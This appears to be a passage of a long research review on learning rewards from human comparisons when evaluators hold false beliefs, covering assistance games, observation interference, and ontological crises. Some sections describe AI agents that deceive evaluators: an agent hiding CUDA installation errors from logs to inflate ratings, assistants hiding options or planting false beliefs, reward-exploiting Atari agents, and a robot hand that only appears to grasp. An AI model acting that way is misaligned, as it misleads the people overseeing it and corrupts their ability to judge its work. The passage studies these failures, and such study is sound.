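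The second axiom connects her preferences over futures to her preferences over clips. When she watches a clip, she imagines what happens next under some policy and some dynamics, both of which may be wrong. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it.

The *alignment theorem* has two parts. First, some combination of a reward and a value estimate V accounts for all her choices between clips. Second, in every such combination, the reward alone ranks complete futures as she does. Because of the second part, the robot can discard V without checking whether it was accurate.

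The proof shows why her beliefs don't affect the result. It constructs a reward by subtracting the average reward per step in the future she imagines from her intended reward. A false belief can change that average, but the same amount is subtracted for every state and action, so her ranking of endless futures stays the same.

The average is the same everywhere only if she expects the robot to settle eventually into the same routine, wherever the clip ended. Someone who thinks one fall would ruin the robot for good doesn't meet this condition. Marklund and Van Roy can extend the axiom by adding fictitious states to cover other cases, such as a person who ignores the future altogether.

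### Which comparisons separate reward from prediction

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the person's preference between every possible pair of clips. Real data cover only a few pairs, and some kinds of pair contain no information about the reward. Suppose that rewards depend only on states, and compare two one-step clips that start in state s and end in x and y. The difference between their scores is

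[r(s) + V(x)] − [r(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y)

The reward cancels. A million such comparisons would show what the designer predicts and nothing about what she wants.

If two clips end in the same state, V cancels instead. Suppose one clip goes straight from cell 2 to cell 3, and the other goes from 2 to 1, back to 2 and then to 3. A designer who only wants the treasure prefers the direct clip by 2 points and picks it with probability 0.88, whether or not she thinks the row wraps around. If she valued each visit to the left edge at 5 points for its own sake, she would prefer the detour by 3 points and pick it with probability 0.95.

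The clips in some pairs must also differ in length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the scores of two equally long clips by the same amount, so we cannot tell from her choices between them whether each step carries a penalty of 1 or a bonus of 1. This makes no difference for a robot that works forever, but the treasure robot's task ends when it reaches the treasure. With a bonus for every step, it would do best to wander and never collect the treasure.

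Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Both simulated people compared pairs of random three-state clips, and the researchers made the task harder by leaving out pairs that ended in the same state. The learner recovered the same reward from either person's choices. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

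Fifteen thousand pairs is a lot for a grid of 25 cells. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per pair, so at that rate one person would need between 12 and 21 hours.

Learning slowed down when the researchers multiplied one person's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, because large predictions obscure the reward's effect on choices. If two clips have equal predicted values, an extra point of reward for one of them raises the probability of choosing it from 0.50 to 0.73. If that clip is already 8 points ahead on predicted value, the same extra point raises the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9999, which is almost impossible to detect. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state, and the benefit was greatest when the predictions were large.

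### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The simulated people chose using the same formula that the learner used to interpret their choices. Real people may instead judge clips by whether the robot made the right decisions, which cumulative advantage measures, rather than by how things turned out. Marklund and Van Roy show that their own method can also fail when someone with false beliefs chooses this way.

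For example, suppose two clips both start with the robot in cell 1 of the row. In the first, it presses "left", bumps against the edge and then moves to cell 2. In the second, it moves straight to cell 2. Someone who judges outcomes prefers the second clip by 1 point, because the bump wasted a step. But someone who judges decisions and thinks the row wraps around rates the clips equally, because pressing "left" seems reasonable to her. If a learner assumes this second person is judging outcomes, it will conclude that bumping carries no penalty.

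Gong and Zhang assume that people judge decisions, and so do Dandekar and colleagues.

The evidence from people doesn't settle which assumption is right. Knox and colleagues found that their model predicted human preferences better than partial return did, which suggests that people look beyond the end of a clip. But their task was deterministic, and in deterministic tasks people who know the rules will give the same answer whether they judge a decision or the change in prospects it brings. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of a question can influence which they do.

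Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Training people to follow a particular preference model brought their preferences close to it, although they may have found it too tiring to apply the training to a new task. Changing only the question people were asked had a significant effect for some models in some settings. A researcher who wants to use bootstrapped return could therefore try asking people which clip leaves the robot better off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the bootstrapped return model for future work, and Marklund and Van Roy tested it only on simulated people.

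### When a means becomes an end

Most systems that learn from comparisons still assume partial return. If people look ahead when they choose, these systems may mistake what people predict for what they want, even if the predictions are correct. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she chose them for their taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

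An environment with three states shows how much harm this confusion can do. We can picture the states as a delivery robot waiting for a parcel (reward 0), carrying one (reward −1) and handing it over (reward M). While waiting, the robot can try to get a parcel, and each try succeeds with a small probability ε. Once it has a parcel, it can keep carrying it or hand it over. After handing it over, it goes back to waiting. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

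Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A robot that always tries to make progress spends on average 100 steps waiting, one carrying and one handing over. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward has a small error and gives the robot b points for carrying a parcel, instead of taking 1 away. Handing over parcels earns b + 100 points every 102 steps, while holding on to one earns b at every step. Holding on is better if

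b > (b + 100)/102

which means b > 0.99. A reward on the means worth 1 percent of the reward on the end is enough to make the robot carry its first parcel forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. In general, with waiting worth 0, the threshold is εM/(1 + ε), so the rarer the opportunities to reach the end, the smaller the error that ruins the policy.

Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a blend of reward and value. Apart from its scale and a constant, the learned reward is

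(1 − β)·r + β·V

where V is now the correct value of each state under the best policy, and β is the *degree of conflation*. Relative to waiting, carrying a parcel has a value of 97 in this example, because a delivery is only one step away. The robot therefore stops delivering once β exceeds about 0.02. They prove that however small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the same thing happens when M is large enough and ε small enough.

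Comparisons can lead a learner to completely conflate what the designer wants with what she predicts. Suppose the designer compares one-step clips that start in the same state, and these comparisons link all the states. A learner that assumes partial return then recovers V, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward. The robot receives 97 points per step for carrying a parcel and 99 for handing it over. Handing it over means a long wait for the next parcel, so the robot never does. This happens even though the designer has made no mistake about the environment and knows exactly what each state is worth.

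The learner could not fix this just by assuming bootstrapped return, because the reward cancels out of every comparison in the data. It would also need pairs of clips that end in the same state. For example, one clip could show the robot waiting and then receiving a parcel, and the other could show it carrying a parcel for one more step. Both end with the robot carrying a parcel, so her preference for the first shows that carrying lowers the reward. The size of M is harder to learn, because she will choose a delivery over a moment of waiting almost every time, whether the delivery is worth 10 points or 100. To tell these values apart, the learner would need her to compare a delivery with many steps of carrying, which requires longer clips.

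Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment prone to this failure. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them without limit. They imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A cured patient leaves, so the AI can cure each patient only once, but it could collect a reward for one-minute successes indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many complex environments, but their proofs cover only the three-state example.

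### What happened in the Atari games

As evidence from real learning systems, Marklund and colleagues cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In that paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned partly from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward. In Private Eye, an agent paced back and forth below the window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

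These cases show the consequences of rewarding a means, but they are weak evidence that human foresight was the cause. The comparisons behind them seem to have come from a program that looked up the game score, which doesn't involve looking ahead. Ibarz and colleagues instead blame imprecise timing. A comparison shows which clip was better but not which moment made it better, so the learned reward can arrive a little early.

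The same study has better evidence about people. The researchers told human contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward learned from their choices sometimes favored dropping the ball, because the agent could then get an easy hit when play restarted.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, the annotator could mark down the useless behavior as soon as it became common.

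### What a hand-written reward lacks

Marklund and Van Roy's method needs far fewer numbers than reconstructing the designer's model of the environment. In Reddy and colleagues' grid, a value estimate takes 49 numbers, while a full set of beliefs about the dynamics takes thousands. However, the robot learns that the designer rates the left edge highly but not why, so it can't tell her that the row has ends.

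The method also assumes that her predictions stay the same while she answers. She might learn from a clip of the robot bumping against the edge that the row doesn't wrap around, and her later choices would then reflect a different V. Marklund and Van Roy suggest an extension in which the person is uncertain about the dynamics and learns from the clips.

A hand-written reward doesn't provide choices between clips. When the delivery robot's designer penalized the corridor, she combined her goal and her forecast in a single number, and the two can't be separated using the reward file alone. Hand-written rewards can also treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues recall an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle and received a reward for moving closer to its destination. It rode in circles around the destination and never arrived.

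A designer who writes her reward in advance also may not know which outcomes will be possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a lower bound on how much information about her wishes a fixed reward must contain to keep a highly capable agent safe. The bound is inversely proportional to the chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If that chance is at most one in a million, the reward must contain about a million times as much information as if the outcome were always possible.

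The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, or at least of those outside its own group. That seems too pessimistic for a designer who wants dry parcels, since this one wish covers many outcomes. But the paper's proposed remedy is useful for her too: the agent should keep updating the reward as it works, by taking feedback and asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

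The delivery robot could start by asking its designer to choose between two simulated deliveries, one through the corridor that ends with a dry parcel and one across the yard that ends with a wet one. She sees how both deliveries end, so her choice doesn't depend on her forecasts. If she picks the corridor, the robot learns about as much as it would if she objected when it set off across the yard, but it learns this before it leaves.

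## Assistants that see more than the people they help

The delivery robot could show its designer two simulated deliveries only because she was still available to choose between them. If she stays available, she can also learn from the robot, which may have information she doesn't. The robot can then act on its best guess about her goal, tell her the facts first, or leave the decision to her.

### One hidden goal, one set of rules

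Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled a person and a robot working together as a game for two players. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. Each player has a set of actions, and the dynamics

T(s′|s, a_H, a_R)

give the probability of each next state s′ when the person takes action a_H and the robot takes action a_R in state s. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The parameter θ stands for the person's goal. Only she observes it, but both players know how likely each goal was at the start.

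The shared reward avoids a problem with copying people's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to get her coffee, not to want coffee itself. The shared reward also gives her a reason to teach the robot. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, with every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

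Suppose θ is 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected people to act as if they were alone would conclude that θ was between 0.5 and 1, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. But 50 of each would be worth 50. So she should make one of each, as long as the robot understands this as a sign that she likes both about equally. She loses 0.02 on what she makes herself and gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

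This signal works only if she knows what the robot can do. In the game, both players plan with a single T, which describes the real environment. Suppose she has read an outdated manual and thinks the robot can make only 40 of each. She sees no point in asking for a mixture, so she makes two paperclips. A well-informed person would make two paperclips only if θ were above 51/92, or about 0.554, so a robot that assumes she knows its abilities rules out the true value.

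A robot that knew about the manual would avoid this mistake and infer only that θ is above 0.5. But its best guess would then be 0.75, so it would still make 90 paperclips. To do better, it has to tell her before she chooses that it can make 50 of each. She will then make one of each, and the robot will make 50 of each in response.

A false belief also makes the game harder to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. If the person has her own model of the dynamics, the robot has to keep track of that too. It also can't assume that she will play her half of the best joint strategy, because she plans her moves for a different game.

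Recent assistance games have become much larger, but the person and the assistant still share the same rules. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400 possible goals, but both still act in one environment with one set of dynamics. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person can calculate what the robot believes about her goal at every step because both players start from the same known prior.

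### Act, inform or defer

The earlier numbers can be used to compare the delivery robot's three options. The robot knows that the corridor is dry and the yard is wet. After seeing the penalty on the corridor, it assigns probability 0.016 to the designer being well informed and wanting a dry parcel, and 0.328 to her being mistaken and wanting the same. The remaining 0.656 is the probability that she wants the corridor empty, whatever she believes about where it is wet. Success is worth 3. The comparison assumes that if the designer chooses the route herself, she always picks the one that looks best to her.

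| What the robot does | Value if both goals were equally likely at first | Value if four designers in five want dry parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the yard | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| Takes the corridor | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| Lets her choose | 2.02 | 1.06 |
| Tells her which route is wet, then lets her choose | 3, minus the cost of telling her | 3, minus the cost of telling her |

In the middle column, letting the designer choose is barely better than crossing the yard, and in the right-hand column it is much worse than taking the corridor. A mistaken designer who wants a dry parcel chooses the yard because of the same false belief that led her to penalize the corridor, so a robot that defers to her repeats her error.

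Informing her first is the best option in both columns as long as the penalty for sending the message is less than about 0.97. The robot also learns more about what she wants. If she picks the yard without knowing that it is wet, there is still a one-third probability that she wants a dry parcel, but if she picks it after being told, she must want the corridor empty, and the robot can remember this for the next delivery.

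The advantage depends on her believing the robot. Suppose that telling her lowers the payoff by 0.5, and that if she doesn't believe the message, she chooses as she would have without it. In the middle column, informing her then beats deferring only if she is more than 51 percent likely to believe the message. If the designer is very skeptical and probably wants a dry parcel, the robot would do better to take the corridor without asking, provided it is right about her mistake.

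*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies deferring in a similar setting. An assistant can take an action at once or propose it to a person, who then approves it or switches the assistant off. Each of them sees only part of the state. If the delivery robot proposed the corridor in such a game, a designer who wanted a dry parcel but wrongly thought the corridor was wet would switch the robot off, even though its plan would have kept the parcel dry.

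Correcting every mistaken belief a person holds would be tiresome, so recent systems are designed to select the ones that matter. *MindHelper* (2026) tests whether a robot can stay silent about a false belief until it hinders the person. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. After he looks and fails to find it, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot compares its own map of a room with its estimate of what a person believes is there. It lists the objects that are far from where the person expects any object of that kind, and a language model selects those that matter for the person's current activity.

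Both systems use a task to judge what is relevant, as did the rescue assistant that could either tell Bob where the medical kit was or carry it to him. But whether the wet yard matters depends on what the designer wants, which the robot doesn't know, so it has to weigh the downside of telling her something irrelevant against the chance that she needs to know.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies an assistant that chooses how much help to give. The simulated user looks at an object in one room of a maze, then has to walk to the matching arm. She knows how the maze works, but her memory of what she saw may decay, and she acts sensibly on whatever she remembers. The assistant considers several possible rates of forgetting. For each rate, it simulates many ways her memory could have changed and works out what she would believe and do. It then gives more weight to the rates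 that predict her actual moves.

In the simulations, this recovered the user's rate of forgetting within 100 steps. The assistant could then give a hint to a slightly forgetful user and tell a very forgetful one which way to go. This is the closest that recent work on assistance comes to helping someone with false beliefs. But the assistant already knows the task, and the user is wrong only about what she saw. A designer who misunderstands lava would be wrong about the dynamics, and the assistant wouldn't know her goal.

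### When a perfect assistant hides information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let the assistant and the person each see only part of the state. The assistant's actions can then affect what the person sees as well as what happens.

In their first example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Logging is off by default, so she can't see whether the installation worked. Running the experiment anyway would lose 0.5 points on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. The best assistant turns logging on first, because the person then runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which gains 0.5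 points on average.

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person it is helping more information. One signal gives more information than another if someone who didn't know the state could produce the second by garbling the first. They prove that an assistant that shares the person's goals never needs observation-interfering actions if it knows nothing that she doesn't.

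An assistant that knows more than the person it is helping may need to hide information from her. Suppose she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software, and it can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version she picks will work.

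If she knows that the assistant filters the list this way, the shorter list gives her more information than the full one, because she can tell which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, hides nothing in this sense. But if she takes the list at face value, she succeeds but wrongly believes that the missing versions don't exist. That does no harm today, but if she later writes a rule for choosing versions on another machine, she will base it on the false belief her assistant gave her.

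In another example, the assistant creates a false belief to learn what she wants. It needs to know whether she prefers computers built for graphics processors or for ordinary ones. Today she is choosing between two ordinary ones, so her choice would not reveal this preference. The assistant therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. It has to interpret her choice using the false belief it gave her, because both machines are actually ordinary.

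In both examples, communication removes the need for interference. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant hides nothing and the person takes what she sees at face value. If she can also send messages freely, she can tell the assistant her preferences instead of revealing them through strange choices. They add that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them, so the incentive to interfere won't disappear entirely.

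A third incentive comes from human error. Suppose a command has two settings, and one is better than the other by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The manual page gives the better setting and the size of the difference, while a summary gives only the better setting. The person chooses by the usual exponential rule with β set to 1. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 points more, picks it 98.2 percent of the time and gains 3.93 points on average. With the manual, she almost always picks it when the difference is 7, but only 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1, so she gains 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore show her the summary.

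This result depends heavily on the rule, which assumes people are careless about small differences even when they know which option is better. Emmons and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with a simulated shopper choosing among five products. Each product had one quality that the shopper could see and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant knew nothing extra, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point.

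The people in these games can be uncertain, but they are not systematically mistaken. Someone who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that things she considers 90 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time. Suppose the yard floods on one day in twenty. A calibrated designer who hadn't checked the yard would put the chance of a flood at 5 percent. She would sometimes be unlucky, but she would never be certain that the yard was dry.

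### Learning from someone who sees only the log

An assistant that learns from ratings has the opposite incentive to the one that turned logging on. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied an evaluator who compares two records of an agent's work without seeing everything the agent did. Let G be the true total reward for a course of events, and let E_B[G|o] be the total she expects, given her beliefs B, after seeing the record o. Then

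P(she prefers o to o′) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·(E_B[G|o] − E_B[G|o′])))

B can be any set of beliefs, including false ones. A standard learner assumes that she saw everything, so it treats the behavior's apparent value as its real value.

In their example, the agent can skip installing CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. Let a working installation be worth 6, a failure with an error message −4, a hidden failure −6, and skipping 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a successful installation leaves the same message in the log with or without that setting. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent having skipped the installation.

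| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if p = 0.5 | Apparent value if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 | −6 |

If p is 0.5, hiding errors looks best, and a standard learner will train the agent to do it. The agent then produces an empty log only when an installation has failed, so the right value for p is 1. With that belief, the evaluator would recognize the failure from the log alone, and hiding errors would gain nothing. Lang and colleagues make the general point that apparent and true values would agree on average if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the true dynamics.

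Their main theorem describes what happens when they don't agree. For any policy, let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates its results and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

apparent value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻

A suboptimal policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than an optimal policy that doesn't look best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when the policy reduces underestimation but lowers true value. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

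Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, because it raises E⁺ from 0 to 1.5. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets her advisor for an hour a week. She could explain her work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning what to do next. If she instead spends the whole hour proving how hard she has worked, her advisor's opinion of her becomes more accurate, but her research suffers. An agent does the same if it fills the log with details an evaluator doesn't want, to keep her from suspecting that it did nothing.

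A learner that knows B can use the formula to search for a G that explains the evaluator's choices, but it may find more than one. The message after a successful installation is the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the learner can infer from her choices only the average value she puts on the two kinds of success. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely when she sees the message. A learner could then value success with hidden errors at 16 and ordinary success at −4, since these also average 6. These values fit all her feedback and make hiding errors the best policy again.

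Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the differences that her feedback can't reveal. They tested both learners on four versions of their installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs were given to the belief-aware learner. The standard learner never found the best behavior, while the belief-aware one found it in three versions. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ambiguity also allowed worse answers. In the remaining version, the agent kept hiding errors.

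They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. The guarantee weakens as the feedback gets closer to being ambiguous.

### Crediting what the evaluator believed

B lists a probability for every complete course of events. Nobody has such detailed beliefs about a complicated task, so Lang and colleagues suggested modeling people's expectations about the few features they care about. Lang and Forré developed this idea by attributing an evaluator's feedback to the features she believed she saw, as in the case of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball.

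The features in a piece of behavior ξ have actual strengths λ(ξ), and she believes their strengths are ε(ξ). The rule that takes each ξ to ε(ξ) is her *belief model*. If w is the list of values she puts on the features, the true value of ξ is w·λ(ξ) and her feedback is w·ε(ξ). For example, there might be two features, "grasped" and "hovering", which she values at 1 and 0.

| What the hand does | Actual features (grasped, hovering) | Features she believes are there | Her rating |
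|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Hovers between the ball and the camera | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Stays away from the ball | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

A learner that ignores her beliefs concludes that hovering is as good as grasping. A learner that accounts for her beliefs infers from the same ratings that a grasp is worth 1. It learns nothing about the value of hovering, because she never believed she was seeing it. She might value hovering at −5 or at 5, and if the learner happens to settle on 5, the robot will hover.

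Lang and Forré define the *remaining ambiguity* as the changes to w that would leave all her feedback the same but alter the true value of some behavior. A belief model is *complete* if there are no such changes. Adding one more clip, in which the hand hovers to the side of the ball and she can see the gap, makes the model in the table complete. She believes (0, 1) and gives this clip a rating of 0, which shows that hovering is worth nothing.

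An evaluator giving feedback needs to recognize each kind of failure at least some of the time, though she doesn't have to catch every instance. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator misses a vulnerability. To learn how much she minds such flaws, an agent needs her opinion of some that she noticed.

So far, the agent has had to know which features she uses. *Covering* relaxes this requirement. The agent uses its own features, with actual strengths λ̂(ξ) and its estimate ε̂(ξ) of what she believes about them. Its model covers hers if a single matrix M translates both lists:

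λ(ξ) = M·λ̂(ξ) and ε(ξ) = M·ε̂(ξ)

For example, the agent may distinguish a grasp with two fingers from a grasp with the whole hand, while she thinks only of "grasped". Adding the agent's two features gives hers. The agent looks for any weights on ε̂ that reproduce her feedback and applies them to λ̂, so it doesn't need to find M. Covering guarantees that at least one set of weights fits her feedback and gives the right true values. If the agent's model is also complete, every set that fits gives the same true values, so the agent can use any of them.

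Adding features to a model makes it more likely to cover a given evaluator's concepts, but makes completeness harder to achieve because her feedback then has to determine more weights. Even a model that covers her concepts can fail if the agent is wrong about her beliefs. If the agent assumes she noticed the gap between the hand and the ball when she didn't, no choice of weights on its features is guaranteed to give the right values.

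Lang and Forré propose getting such a model from a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its internal activity might supply thousands of features, and the evaluator's concepts may well be combinations of them. Developers would adapt the network to mimic her beliefs about the behavior she judged and use the resulting activity as ε̂. They would fit weights to her ratings, then apply the same weights to activity that represents what really happened.

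The last step is the riskiest because the same weights would have to work on the network's representations of both "she believes the ball is in the hand" and "the ball is in the hand". If adapting the network to mimic her changed how its features are arranged, the weights could fit her ratings perfectly and still give the wrong values for what happened.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal as of December 2026. Lang and Forré call it preliminary, invite others to try it, and call for work on assistance games in which people have faulty beliefs. For a first test, researchers could film the robot hand from two angles and show evaluators only the misleading view. The researchers would know what had happened and could ask the evaluators what they thought they had seen.

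## Goals about things that do not exist

A designer can be wrong about what exists. If she wants a robot to please ghosts, the robot may interpret her correctly and then find nothing in its own model that her goal applies to. By contrast, an evaluator who wrongly thinks a robot hand has grasped a ball still wants something the robot can do. Dry parcels and safe end states are also real, so an agent that infers those goals can look for them in the true model. Even where Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that no single reward suits both the designer's model and the true one, the two models contained the same states.

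### Gin and petrol

The philosopher Bernard Williams describes an easier case in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and has some petrol that he believes is gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. One argument that he does have a reason is that, if he drank it, his desire and belief would explain the act just as they would if the belief were true. Williams answers that a statement about someone's reasons should also be one that person could reach by deliberating well.

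Williams's rule is that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that the act would satisfy it. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he mistakenly thinks it is gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that mistake, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it. A helper should therefore take the bottle away and pour him some gin.

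The bottle and gin both exist in the helper's model, so the helper can't choose between the two desires by checking which one makes sense in that model. It has to work out which desire would remain if the false belief were corrected. Similarly, the delivery robot's designer may want the robot to avoid the corridor only because she thinks it is wet, while her wish for a dry parcel doesn't depend on that belief.

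### Goals that live in a person's model

The man's deeper desire was easy to find, and gin exists. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that a helper can't always count on this. He imagines a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model of the world, who chooses the actions with the highest expected value. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the variables in her model are *latent*, which means that she infers them instead of observing them. She receives light and sound, and infers trees, cars and other people's happiness.
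2. Her goals are mostly about latent variables, and she wants them to have certain values in reality, whatever she believes about them. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, though she will never find out.
3. These variables belong to her model, and some of them may match nothing in the world. People have concepts of ghosts and perpetual motion machines.
4. A helper that plans with her model may therefore predict badly, while a helper that plans with a better one may find that her goal is undefined.

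Wentworth uses the term *pointers problem* for the task of finding what, if anything, a latent variable corresponds to. He thinks it is often solvable. Even an alien could discover the pattern we call "tree", because one can learn about other trees by examining one.

An AI can misjudge what a person values when it infers her values from her rankings or choices. Suppose it shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives low ranks to worlds with mass graves in the news, but she doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because she can't predict all their consequences. Some actions may not even fit into her model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Her own choices don't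 reveal everything she values either, since she may care about the happiness of people her actions will never affect.

These examples involve different problems. The genocide exists in both models, but the AI mistakenly treats the person's estimate as the thing she cares about, much like a learner that rewards hidden errors because the log shows none. Better evidence could correct that mistake, but it can't solve the problem in the ghost example, because there is no ghost for the helper to please.

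### From four squares to five

De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent can face the same difficulty when it replaces its own model. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate a state against its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things a model includes.

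His solution is to translate the new model's states into the old one's. Let φ(t|s) be the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t. If U is the agent's original utility function, its utility for the new state is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s)·U(t)

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and makes each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts for that action. The same should hold in the other direction, and matching states should produce the same sensor readings. The method therefore minimizes

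Σ [KL(T₁‖ψT₀φ) + KL(T₀‖φT₁ψ)] + KL(A₁‖A₀φ) + KL(A₀‖A₁ψ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, T₀ and T₁ are the old and new dynamics for each action, and A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of the sensor readings. The sum runs over actions. (The published formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes the sizes incompatible. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

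De Blanc tried the method on an agent that thinks it is in a hallway of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the hallway has five squares. The table shows the best mapping his program found in ten runs, with rounded probabilities.

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 (goal) | New utility |
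|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent goes to square 5, as most people would expect. If its goal had been square 3 in the old model, the new utilities would be 1 for square 4 and 0.5 for square 3, so the agent would stand one step from the right-hand end. That is correct if its designer wanted it next to the end square, but wrong if she wanted it at the third door from the left. The mapping gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on the structure of the two models, not on her reasons.

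De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. It also relies on the two models being similar, which he expects because both are models of the same reality.

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change and whose model treats coins as basic objects. When a prankster replaces this model with particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function can no longer find any coins. One commenter on the post points out that a thing that isn't real is far harder to deal with than one that isn't basic. A sufficiently detailed description could still pick out coins because they consist of particles, but no particles make up a ghost.

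Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is sure to carry over from one agent to another. They assume that two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each agent's latent variables explain every connection between those parts. The first agent's variables are then guaranteed to be functions of the second's, whatever variables the second uses, if and only if each part alone reveals the values of the first agent's variables. The temperature of a gas nearly meets this condition, because any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals it.

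A ghost's mood fails the test if nothing observable reveals it. If the designer thinks pleased ghosts bring good harvests, her predictions about harvests also differ from the robot's, which violates the first assumption. However, the theorem allows the agents to disagree about other parts of the world, so her other concepts can still carry over despite her belief in ghosts.

### When the ghosts support everything else

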